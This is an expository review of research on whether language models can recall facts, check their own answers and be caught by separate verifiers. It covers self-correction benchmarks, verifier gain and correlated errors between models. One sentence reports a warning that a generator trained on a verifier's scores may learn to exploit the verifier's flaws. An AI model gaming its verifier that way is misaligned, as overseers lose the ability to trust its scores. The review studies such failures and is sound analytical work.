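In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that recall remains a problem in larger models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

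By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without thinking first.

The definitions exaggerate this difference somewhat. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The passage might also help a model work out an answer it hadn't stored.

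The questions about Oasis allow a more direct comparison of recall and recognition. Nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions, which asked for what came first in the original text, such as the band. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple choice, the reverse ones were no harder, and for nine models they were easier, so the models could recognise the band even when they couldn't name it.

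Thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored, which suggests that thinking mostly helped them recall stored facts.

This seems to conflict with a result from Davidson and colleagues. When they raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4 still produced 45% of the answers. It accepted more true candidates (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%). In the smaller GPT 5.4 Mini, acceptance of true candidates rose from 71% to 91%, while rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. More effort mainly made these two models more likely to accept a candidate, whether true or false. The Gemini models changed less, except for the smallest, which became less likely to accept candidates.

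However, those models were already reasoning a little at the low setting. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions that got at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Reasoning therefore produced right answers that the models hardly ever gave without it.

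Part of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on its content. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model must have been using the extra computation. Repeating it beyond about 2,000 tokens worsened the results on the harder set.

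The rest of the improvement came mostly from related facts that the model mentioned while reasoning. The researchers collected these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the list to the same model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement. People sometimes recall a word on the tip of their tongue in a similar way, by thinking of things connected with it. But the model sometimes invented the related facts, and when it did, its final answer was more likely to be false.

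Going from no reasoning to some may therefore matter more than going from low to medium. The choice of facts could also explain the difference, because a lottery draw has few related facts that might help a model recall the numbers.

### Producing well and judging badly

Some earlier research pointed the other way. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that models could produce work they didn't understand. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising an article or continuing a conversation. Each task had one version in which the model or person wrote a response and another in which they picked the right response from several. In ten of the sets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at picking, and in seven of those both models did.

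The difference was larger when the choices were harder. In one summarising task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the others were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. It could also answer simple questions about its own writing incorrectly. After producing a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, it answered that they had sketched only one.

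The generative AI paradox compares models with people. West and colleagues argue that a person who writes as well as GPT-4 would be better at judging than GPT-4 is. A model could be a worse judge than such a person and still judge more accurately than it writes.

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in facts, using 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly, and 80% of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. GPT-3.5 scored 79% at answering and 62% at judging. Google's PaLM 2 was slightly better at judging, with 66% for answering and 70% for judging. Most of the shortfall in judging came from answers by a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, which often went on to write new questions. When GPT-4 judged the other two models, it was right about as often as when it answered.

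A tendency to agree seems to explain much of the models' bad judging. Oh and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 accepted 68% of other models' false answers to questions it had itself answered correctly. PaLM 2 accepted 84% and GPT-4 20%. GPT-3.5 also accepted 73% of right answers to questions it had got wrong, while PaLM 2 accepted 89% and GPT-4 78%. This is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 recognised facts they had failed to produce, because they accepted false answers almost as often. GPT-4's result is better evidence of recognition, although it is based on only 45 answers.

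Davidson and colleagues think the paradox concerns a different kind of task from factual recall. Finding a subtle error in a summary requires comparing it closely with a long article, whereas judging a basketball score only requires knowing the score.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met the researchers' requirements. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with half for random guessing.

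A model could succeed at either producing an answer or judging it, yet fail at the other. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill a gap in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

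## Can a model find its own errors by checking its answer?

GPT-4o spotted its own bad rhyme once someone asked about it. A model that can do this might avoid some mistakes by routinely checking its answers, which is known as self-critique. A user can ask the model to check its answer in the same conversation. Software can show the model a question with its answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. Someone can also paste the answer into a fresh session, where the model can't see how the answer was produced.

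A model checks its answer with the same parameters that produced the answer, so the check adds no new facts. If the check improves the answer, the model could in some sense have done better the first time.

### A second look in the same conversation

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models a question, told them to review their answer and report any problems, and then asked the question again with the review in the context. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point on GSM8K, but a single round cut its accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions from 75.8% to 38.1%.

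Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the software kept it, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's common-sense score rose to 89.7%. Another gain, from 44% to 67% on a constrained writing task, came from a review prompt that explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

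A model that is usually right can gain little from checking its answers. GPT-4 got 4.5% of the maths problems wrong, so correcting every error would add only 4.5 points to its accuracy. If the review also turned 5% of its right answers into wrong ones, it would lose 4.8 points, more than it could gain.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study in which prompting alone had reliably produced self-correction on general tasks. They concluded that the bottleneck was the feedback. Models improved when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, such as a program that runs their code, or when developers had trained them on many examples of correction. Prompting alone worked only on unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model could split an answer into parts and check each one.

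Newer models do better, at least where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a puzzle called SAT, which asks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers, its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones.

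The same model gained much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, because for every hundred questions it corrected 11 wrong answers but changed 8.5 right answers to wrong ones. It abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers, though many of those were probably lucky guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 34.2%, corrected 10.6 answers per hundred and spoiled 9.3. On a third benchmark, Stav and colleagues found larger gains in the parts where two other models rated the answers easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). A half-remembered birthday is among the hardest answers to verify, because the model has no reasoning steps to check.

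### One error in two places

A model may leave an error in its answer because it can't recognise the error or because it doesn't check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by changing only where the error appears in the conversation. In one version, the model's own reply already contains the error, such as "The answer is 3" after a question about 1 + 1, and the model continues writing from there. In the other, the user's message contains the question followed by the same wrong answer.

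Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from solutions that models had written. The 14 models were all open ones, either without reasoning training or with reasoning switched off. On average, they reached the right answer this often:

| | Error in the model's reply | Same error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
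|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School maths | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The "blind spot" is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For the school maths row it is 1 − 18/88, or about 79%. The average over all models and tests was 64.5%. Two commercial models had lower figures, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

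The last column of the table shows the results of adding "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "Wait" contains no information about the question or the mistake, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors but did not do so when answering normally.

Training seems to cause the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the examples developers use for post-training. The typical example had none in ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of those examples were unrelated to maths, but the model still got better at correcting maths errors, so it had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new knowledge.

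Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning examples did slightly better on school maths when the error was in its own reply (92%) than when it was in the user's message (89%). Qwen3-14B averaged 12% across the three tests with reasoning off, 87% with "Wait" added, and 84% with reasoning on.

Such corrections don't always appear in the written reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* measures final answers, but *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning and examined that too. On school maths, models from DeepSeek's R1 family left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it openly less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked more often, in 43% of the school problems and 82% of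 a harder set.

The 64.5% may not reflect a bias towards the model's own work. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where the reply begins. Every question in the test also contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

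The errors were also planted, and Tsui warns that the figure does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. To estimate this, Tsui took errors that three small models had actually made and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. On factual questions, the figures were 5.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models could have caught the errors they corrected here, but they may not have known enough to catch the rest.

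### Detecting, locating and repairing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step and repairing it. Three older models each solved 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and Li kept only the wrong solutions. Li then asked the models to say whether each solution was correct and, in a separate test, to check and fix it. In a further test, the models first had to name the step they thought was faulty, and Li gave them that suggestion back as a hint.

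| | Wrong solutions | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. It presumably did this by generating new solutions, which does not require recognizing that the first ones were wrong. A successful correction is therefore weak evidence that a model can evaluate its answers.

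GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem, detecting many errors but repairing few. But Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Without a false rejection rate, we can't tell whether the 82% detection rate reflects an ability to distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones or a tendency to call any solution wrong.

Li reports whether the models' hints helped, but not how often the models located the right step. The hints roughly halved the number of repairs for GPT-3.5 and Claude, perhaps because they pointed to the wrong step. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

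Li also argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to repair. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems but repaired only five of its thirty errors, the smallest share of any model tested. The idea is plausible, since most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation and most of DeepSeek's were misreadings or faulty logic. However, the models classified their own errors, and with so few errors to repair, DeepSeek's true repair rate could plausibly be between 6% and 35%.

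Allowing up to three rounds of checking raised the repair rate to 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude. These results have the same flaw as those from the early studies that used an answer key. Only wrong solutions went through the extra rounds, so checking could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Starting a fresh session

A wrong answer can lead a model to make further mistakes in the same conversation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. It said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a new session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

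Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. The models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" first and then wrote a justification to match. When the answer was wrong, they extracted the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of these claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Because all the claims were false, a tendency to say no would also have produced high scores. Even so, GPT-4 had stated claims that it rejected when asked about them separately.

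This suggests that a model might check an answer better in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one.

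| Review | Errors found | Complaints that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28% | 26% | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21% | 21.7 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 22% | 27% | 23.8 |
| Fresh session, text only | 27% | 32% | 28.6 |

The fresh session given only the text clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that the ranking held in only one of three runs. In another run, most of the recorded complaints from same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded them because they may not have been genuine model output.

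The remaining result is harder to interpret because the texts and same-session reviews were in Korean, while the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English. Claude Opus 4.6 also planted the errors deliberately rather than reasoning its way into them. A fresh session might help more with errors like GPT-4's false factorisation, which followed from an answer the model had already given.

No condition found even a third of the errors. In Song's own paper, seven of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Two rounds of review missed these errors before a session specifically for checking references found them.

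### Asking whether a statement is true

*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested whether models can recognize factual errors in sentences they wrote themselves. Each model paraphrased true sentences and then changed one detail to make a plausible falsehood. For example, a sentence about the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey was changed to say he was from Ireland. The model then had to say whether each sentence contained misinformation.

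GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered yes or no straight away and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first, so its false acceptance rate fell from 78% to 42%. The paper's precision figures imply that the model's false rejection rate also rose, from about 4% to 11%. The model therefore became somewhat more likely to reject any sentence, but most of the gain came from better telling false sentences from true ones. GPT-4 Turbo's results were almost the same.

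Detection was better for facts about things with more Wikipedia page views. GPT-3.5 caught over 80% of the falsehoods in some areas of geography and business, but under 40% in some areas about people and entertainment. As Kadotani and colleagues argue, reasoning seems to help a model use what it knows, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

The researchers intended the false sentences to stand in for natural hallucinations, but the resemblance is loose. When they blanked out the changed detail and had the model fill it in, it produced the same falsehood 3.17% of the time, about four times the rate they would expect by chance. The model would therefore rarely have made these particular errors unprompted, and it may catch them more easily than its own.

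Training can make a model check the answers it actually gives. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models on examples of such checking. In each example, a model answers a question, asks itself a related question, answers that, and then answers the original again. It abstains if its two answers to the original disagree. The training skipped false answers within the examples so that the models would learn to check them without learning to repeat them.

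On trivia questions, the trained check cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7% and its right answers only from 77.0% to 74.3%. Training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong reduced wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced right answers to 64.3%. Sampling several answers and abstaining when they differed did nearly as well as the trained check on Gemma 2 9B, but on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B it reduced right answers from 55.5% to 14.8%. The trained check also looks for disagreement between answers, so both methods may miss a false answer that the model gives every time.

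### Errors that a model is sure of

*Delusions of Large Language Models* focuses on these stubborn false answers. It counts a wrong answer as a delusion if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its right answers on the same test. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens, by how often repeated samples agreed, and by asking the model how confident it was.

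The share of errors that count as delusions depends heavily on how confidence is measured. Llama 3.1 8B got 28.8% of trivia questions wrong. Of those errors, 25.5% were delusions when measured by token probability, 20.1% by agreement, and 69.1% by one form of stated confidence. For Mistral 7B, the same form of stated confidence gave 92%, probably because its stated confidence is useless. If a model says it is 100% sure nearly every time, its confidence in nearly all its errors will be above the average.

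Averaging three of the better measures gives a more believable estimate, that delusions make up 17% of errors for Llama 3.1 8B and 34% for Qwen2.5 72B. Between the Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 24.7% of all questions, but delusions fell only from 9.0% to 8.4%. Most of the reduction was therefore in errors the model was unsure about, which a check could have caught most easily.

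Self-critique did little to reduce the remaining errors. The researchers told models to reconsider each answer and to reply "I insist" only if they found it completely accurate. The models gave this reply much more often for delusions than for other wrong answers. When told to say "I don't know" if it had any doubt, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 52% of the questions on which it had made ordinary errors and 24% of those on which it had produced delusions. Some difference is expected, since a model should keep the answers it is more confident in.

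The researchers then trained Llama on a mix of questions, half of which it had answered wrongly, with "I don't know" as the target answer for that half. The trained model declined 91% of the questions that had led to ordinary errors and 73% of those that had led to delusions. But it declined 57% of all questions, so it must also have declined roughly 45% of the questions it had answered correctly. That false rejection rate is very high, though the gap between 45% and 73% suggests that the model could still partly distinguish its delusions from its right answers.

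Repeating a false answer in training may cause delusions. When researchers mixed false answers into training examples about fictional entities, delusions increased faster if the false answers to a question were all the same than if they varied. A popular myth would have the same effect.

Outside information worked much better. With 20 relevant passages for each question, Llama's delusions fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of all questions, its other errors fell from 21.5% to 6.9%, and its right answers rose from 69.3% to 88.2%. Delusions fell by almost the same proportion as other errors, so they didn't resist evidence the way a patient's delusions do. However, Llama received the passages before it answered, and a better comparison would provide them after it had committed to an answer.

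Voting among models was less effective and discarded more right answers. When the software kept Llama's answer only if at least one of three other models agreed, delusions fell to 4.3% and other errors to 7.6%, but right answers fell to 58.8%. When all three had to agree, delusions fell to 1.2% and right answers to 31.1%. Voting removed a smaller share of delusions than of other errors, perhaps because models trained on similar text share the same delusions.

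### Which failures of evaluation these are

An evaluation failure can occur because the model lacks the information to judge, because no check runs, or because a warning signal has no effect. In Tsui's planted errors and GPT-4's false factorisation, the problem was mostly that no check ran, since a single word or a new session was enough to expose the errors. The same is true of the falsehoods that GPT-3.5 caught only when it reasoned first. Developers have largely dealt with this problem in maths by training models to reason.

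Missing information is the more likely explanation for most delusions and for many of the natural errors that Tsui's models couldn't correct even in a user's message. In these cases, supplying relevant text changes the answers a lot, while asking again changes little. Missing information doesn't explain everything, because after training, Llama still refused more often on questions that had produced delusions than on those it had answered correctly. It may have been responding to some general cue, such as how obscure the topic was.

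GPT-4's errors in Huang's experiment fit none of the three, because the model rejected answers that were right. Any remedy that makes a model check its answers more often risks causing more of these false rejections.

An unused warning signal is hard to find by asking a model to check its answer, because the request may create the signal. Tsui came closest to avoiding this problem by altering a model's hidden states without asking it to check. When Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states were shifted towards those it had when the error was in the user's message, its accuracy on school maths rose from 2% to 26%. An equally large shift in a random direction had no effect. But the experiment shows only that something was preventing the correction, and the model may not have detected the error until the shift.

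## Does a separate verifier catch errors that the model misses?

A verifier is a model or program that judges another model's answers. Self-critique adds no new facts, but a verifier may have information or skills that the first model lacks. Usually, the first model, called the generator, answers the same question several times. The verifier scores each answer, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. If no score is high enough, the software can abstain by returning no answer.

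### Grading a hundred solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early and influential verifier for the GSM8K school maths problems. They had a version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. On new problems, the verifier ranked 100 solutions and the software returned the top one. Given enough training problems, this improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

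With the smaller of the two models, accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then began to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the verifier rates highly. If one solution in a thousand is wrong but highly rated, a pool of ten will rarely contain one, but a pool of a thousand will contain at least one 63% of the time.

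A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. The labels may have encouraged this, because they counted a solution as correct even when it reached the right number through bad reasoning.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge individual steps instead. They collected 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions, favouring wrong solutions that their current verifier rated highly. The finished verifier estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities. A solution with nineteen steps at 99% and one at 10% therefore scores about 8%.

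This verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. On 234 questions from recent exams, choosing from 100 solutions to each, it was right on 72.9%. A verifier trained only on final answers was right on 63.8%, not much better than taking the most common answer (61.3%). The two verifiers had different training data, but judging steps also worked better than judging final answers in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

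Many newer verifiers are ordinary language models that write out their reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) cites evidence that these do better than earlier verifiers, which only produced a score. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained on a verifier's scores may learn to exploit the verifier's flaws without reasoning any better. Where possible, a program can check the answer instead. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such checks from final answers to individual steps, and mentions recent work that uses formal tools, rather than people, to train step verifiers.

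### How much a verifier adds

A verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, and it improves nothing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. With *g* for the share of candidates that are false, *m* for the false acceptance rate and *f* for the false rejection rate,

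gain = (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *g*)(1 − *f*) + *gm*) − (1 − *g*)

In the earlier example (*g* = 0.4, *m* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1), the gain is 13 points, from 60% to 73%. If the verifier accepts 80% of false candidates instead of 50%, the gain falls to 3 points.

The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts. It predicted the actual improvements well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

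They then compared three choices of verifier, using open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on nine benchmarks. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, slightly larger when the verifier was a model of a different size from the same family, and largest when the verifier came from another family. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more of the false answers from their own family, including their own, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

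The strongest models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, probably because they had already checked their answers while writing them. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen 3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. If a model corrects the mistakes it recognises as it writes, those that remain are mostly ones it would also miss on a second check.

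A model accepted another model's false answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike. But differences in model strength may explain part of the advantage of using a verifier from another family. A strong model that judges itself has to catch a strong model's errors, whereas the models it judges in other families are weaker on average and leave more room for improvement.

Verifiers helped most with maths, sudoku and logic puzzles, and less with questions that depend on knowledge. A second model can help with a knowledge question if it has learned the fact, but otherwise it has no quick way to check the answer.

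A good verifier could still help newer models. Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, gave models eight attempts at each of 86 competition maths problems. GPT-5.4-mini's attempts included a right answer for 54.7% of the problems, but when the model chose among them, it picked a right answer for only 41.9%. Using a stronger verifier from another model family raised that figure by 3.5 points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These differences are only three problems and two problems respectively, so they are weak evidence for any rule about choosing a verifier.

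### Which errors get through

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They looked separately at the right answers the verifiers accepted and the wrong answers the verifiers rejected.

Harder problems mainly raised the false rejection rate. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved this kind of mistake. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the verifiers caught.

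The share of errors that a verifier caught depended heavily on the strength of the generator. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, which might account for some of the difference, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. Weak generators make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which makes the result look like a good solution.

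A better generator could therefore lead to more false answers after checking. Suppose that 40% of the weaker model's candidates are false and the verifier accepts 32% of those, so users see false answers to about 13% of questions. If the verifier accepts 83% of the stronger model's false candidates, that model must cut its share of false candidates to about 15% to do equally well.

Stronger verifiers usually judged better, especially on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, however, their accuracy stopped improving at about 65%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o also had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the generator's errors.

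A verifier can close much of the accuracy gap between a weaker generator and a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

### Two checks with the same weakness

If two verifiers each miss half of the false answers, the second can be expected to catch half of those the first misses only if their errors are independent.

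Suppose that half of all false answers are convincing and pass any check 90% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and pass 10% of the time. One check lets through 50% overall. But nine-tenths of the false answers that pass are convincing ones, so the second check lets through 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). That leaves 41% of the original false answers, whereas independent checks would leave 25%. Further checks help slowly:

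| Number of checks | False answers that pass them all | If the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 0.1% |

Each check also has a cost in true answers. If every check independently turns away 10% of them, only 35% survive all ten.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two checks. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

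share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the two checks always fail together. With both rates at 50%, the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.25*ρ*, so the 41% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.64.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models to judge the same claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their verdicts. In the example, a verifier with that correlation would let through 31%. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent.

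They also used probes to read verdicts from the models' hidden states. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related. This seems to conflict with the advantage Lu and colleagues found for verifiers from other families, but there the verifier judged answers another model had written. In this experiment neither model had written the claims, so neither had any bias towards its own style of answer.

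Other studies have found stronger correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them for 15 recent models answering a mix of fairly easy questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations from 0.74 to 0.82 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures cover wrong answers and bad forecasts rather than accepted falsehoods, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest independence is unlikely.

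Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails on the same problem. Chen gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and all 67 missed the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations would predict. If the answer key was wrong for a few of those 17, the true excess would be smaller.

Different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. A model that judges another by comparing the other's answers with its own will therefore mark some shared mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues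 found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

In a test on Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly, so on about 14% of the questions, the vote missed a right answer that some model had given.

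Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. With the bias towards yes removed, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the models' shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so neither model contradicts itself and the method can't detect the error.

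### Opinions, documents and proofs

Asking a second model for its opinion adds only what that model learned in training, and much of that may come from the same web pages the first model learned from. Comparing an answer with documents can add information that neither model has. Software can do this in much the same way as HalluHard's automated judge, which found sources and had a model decide whether they supported each claim. A search might find the real title of Adam Kalai's dissertation even if no model can recall it.

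Such a check can fail if the search misses the right document or finds one that repeats a popular myth. The model may also misread a good source. HalluHard's judge disagreed with human annotators on about 12% of decisions about content.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested something close to the reading step alone. Nine models from seven families read pairs of short texts and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 pairs, their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

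Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With *k* = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

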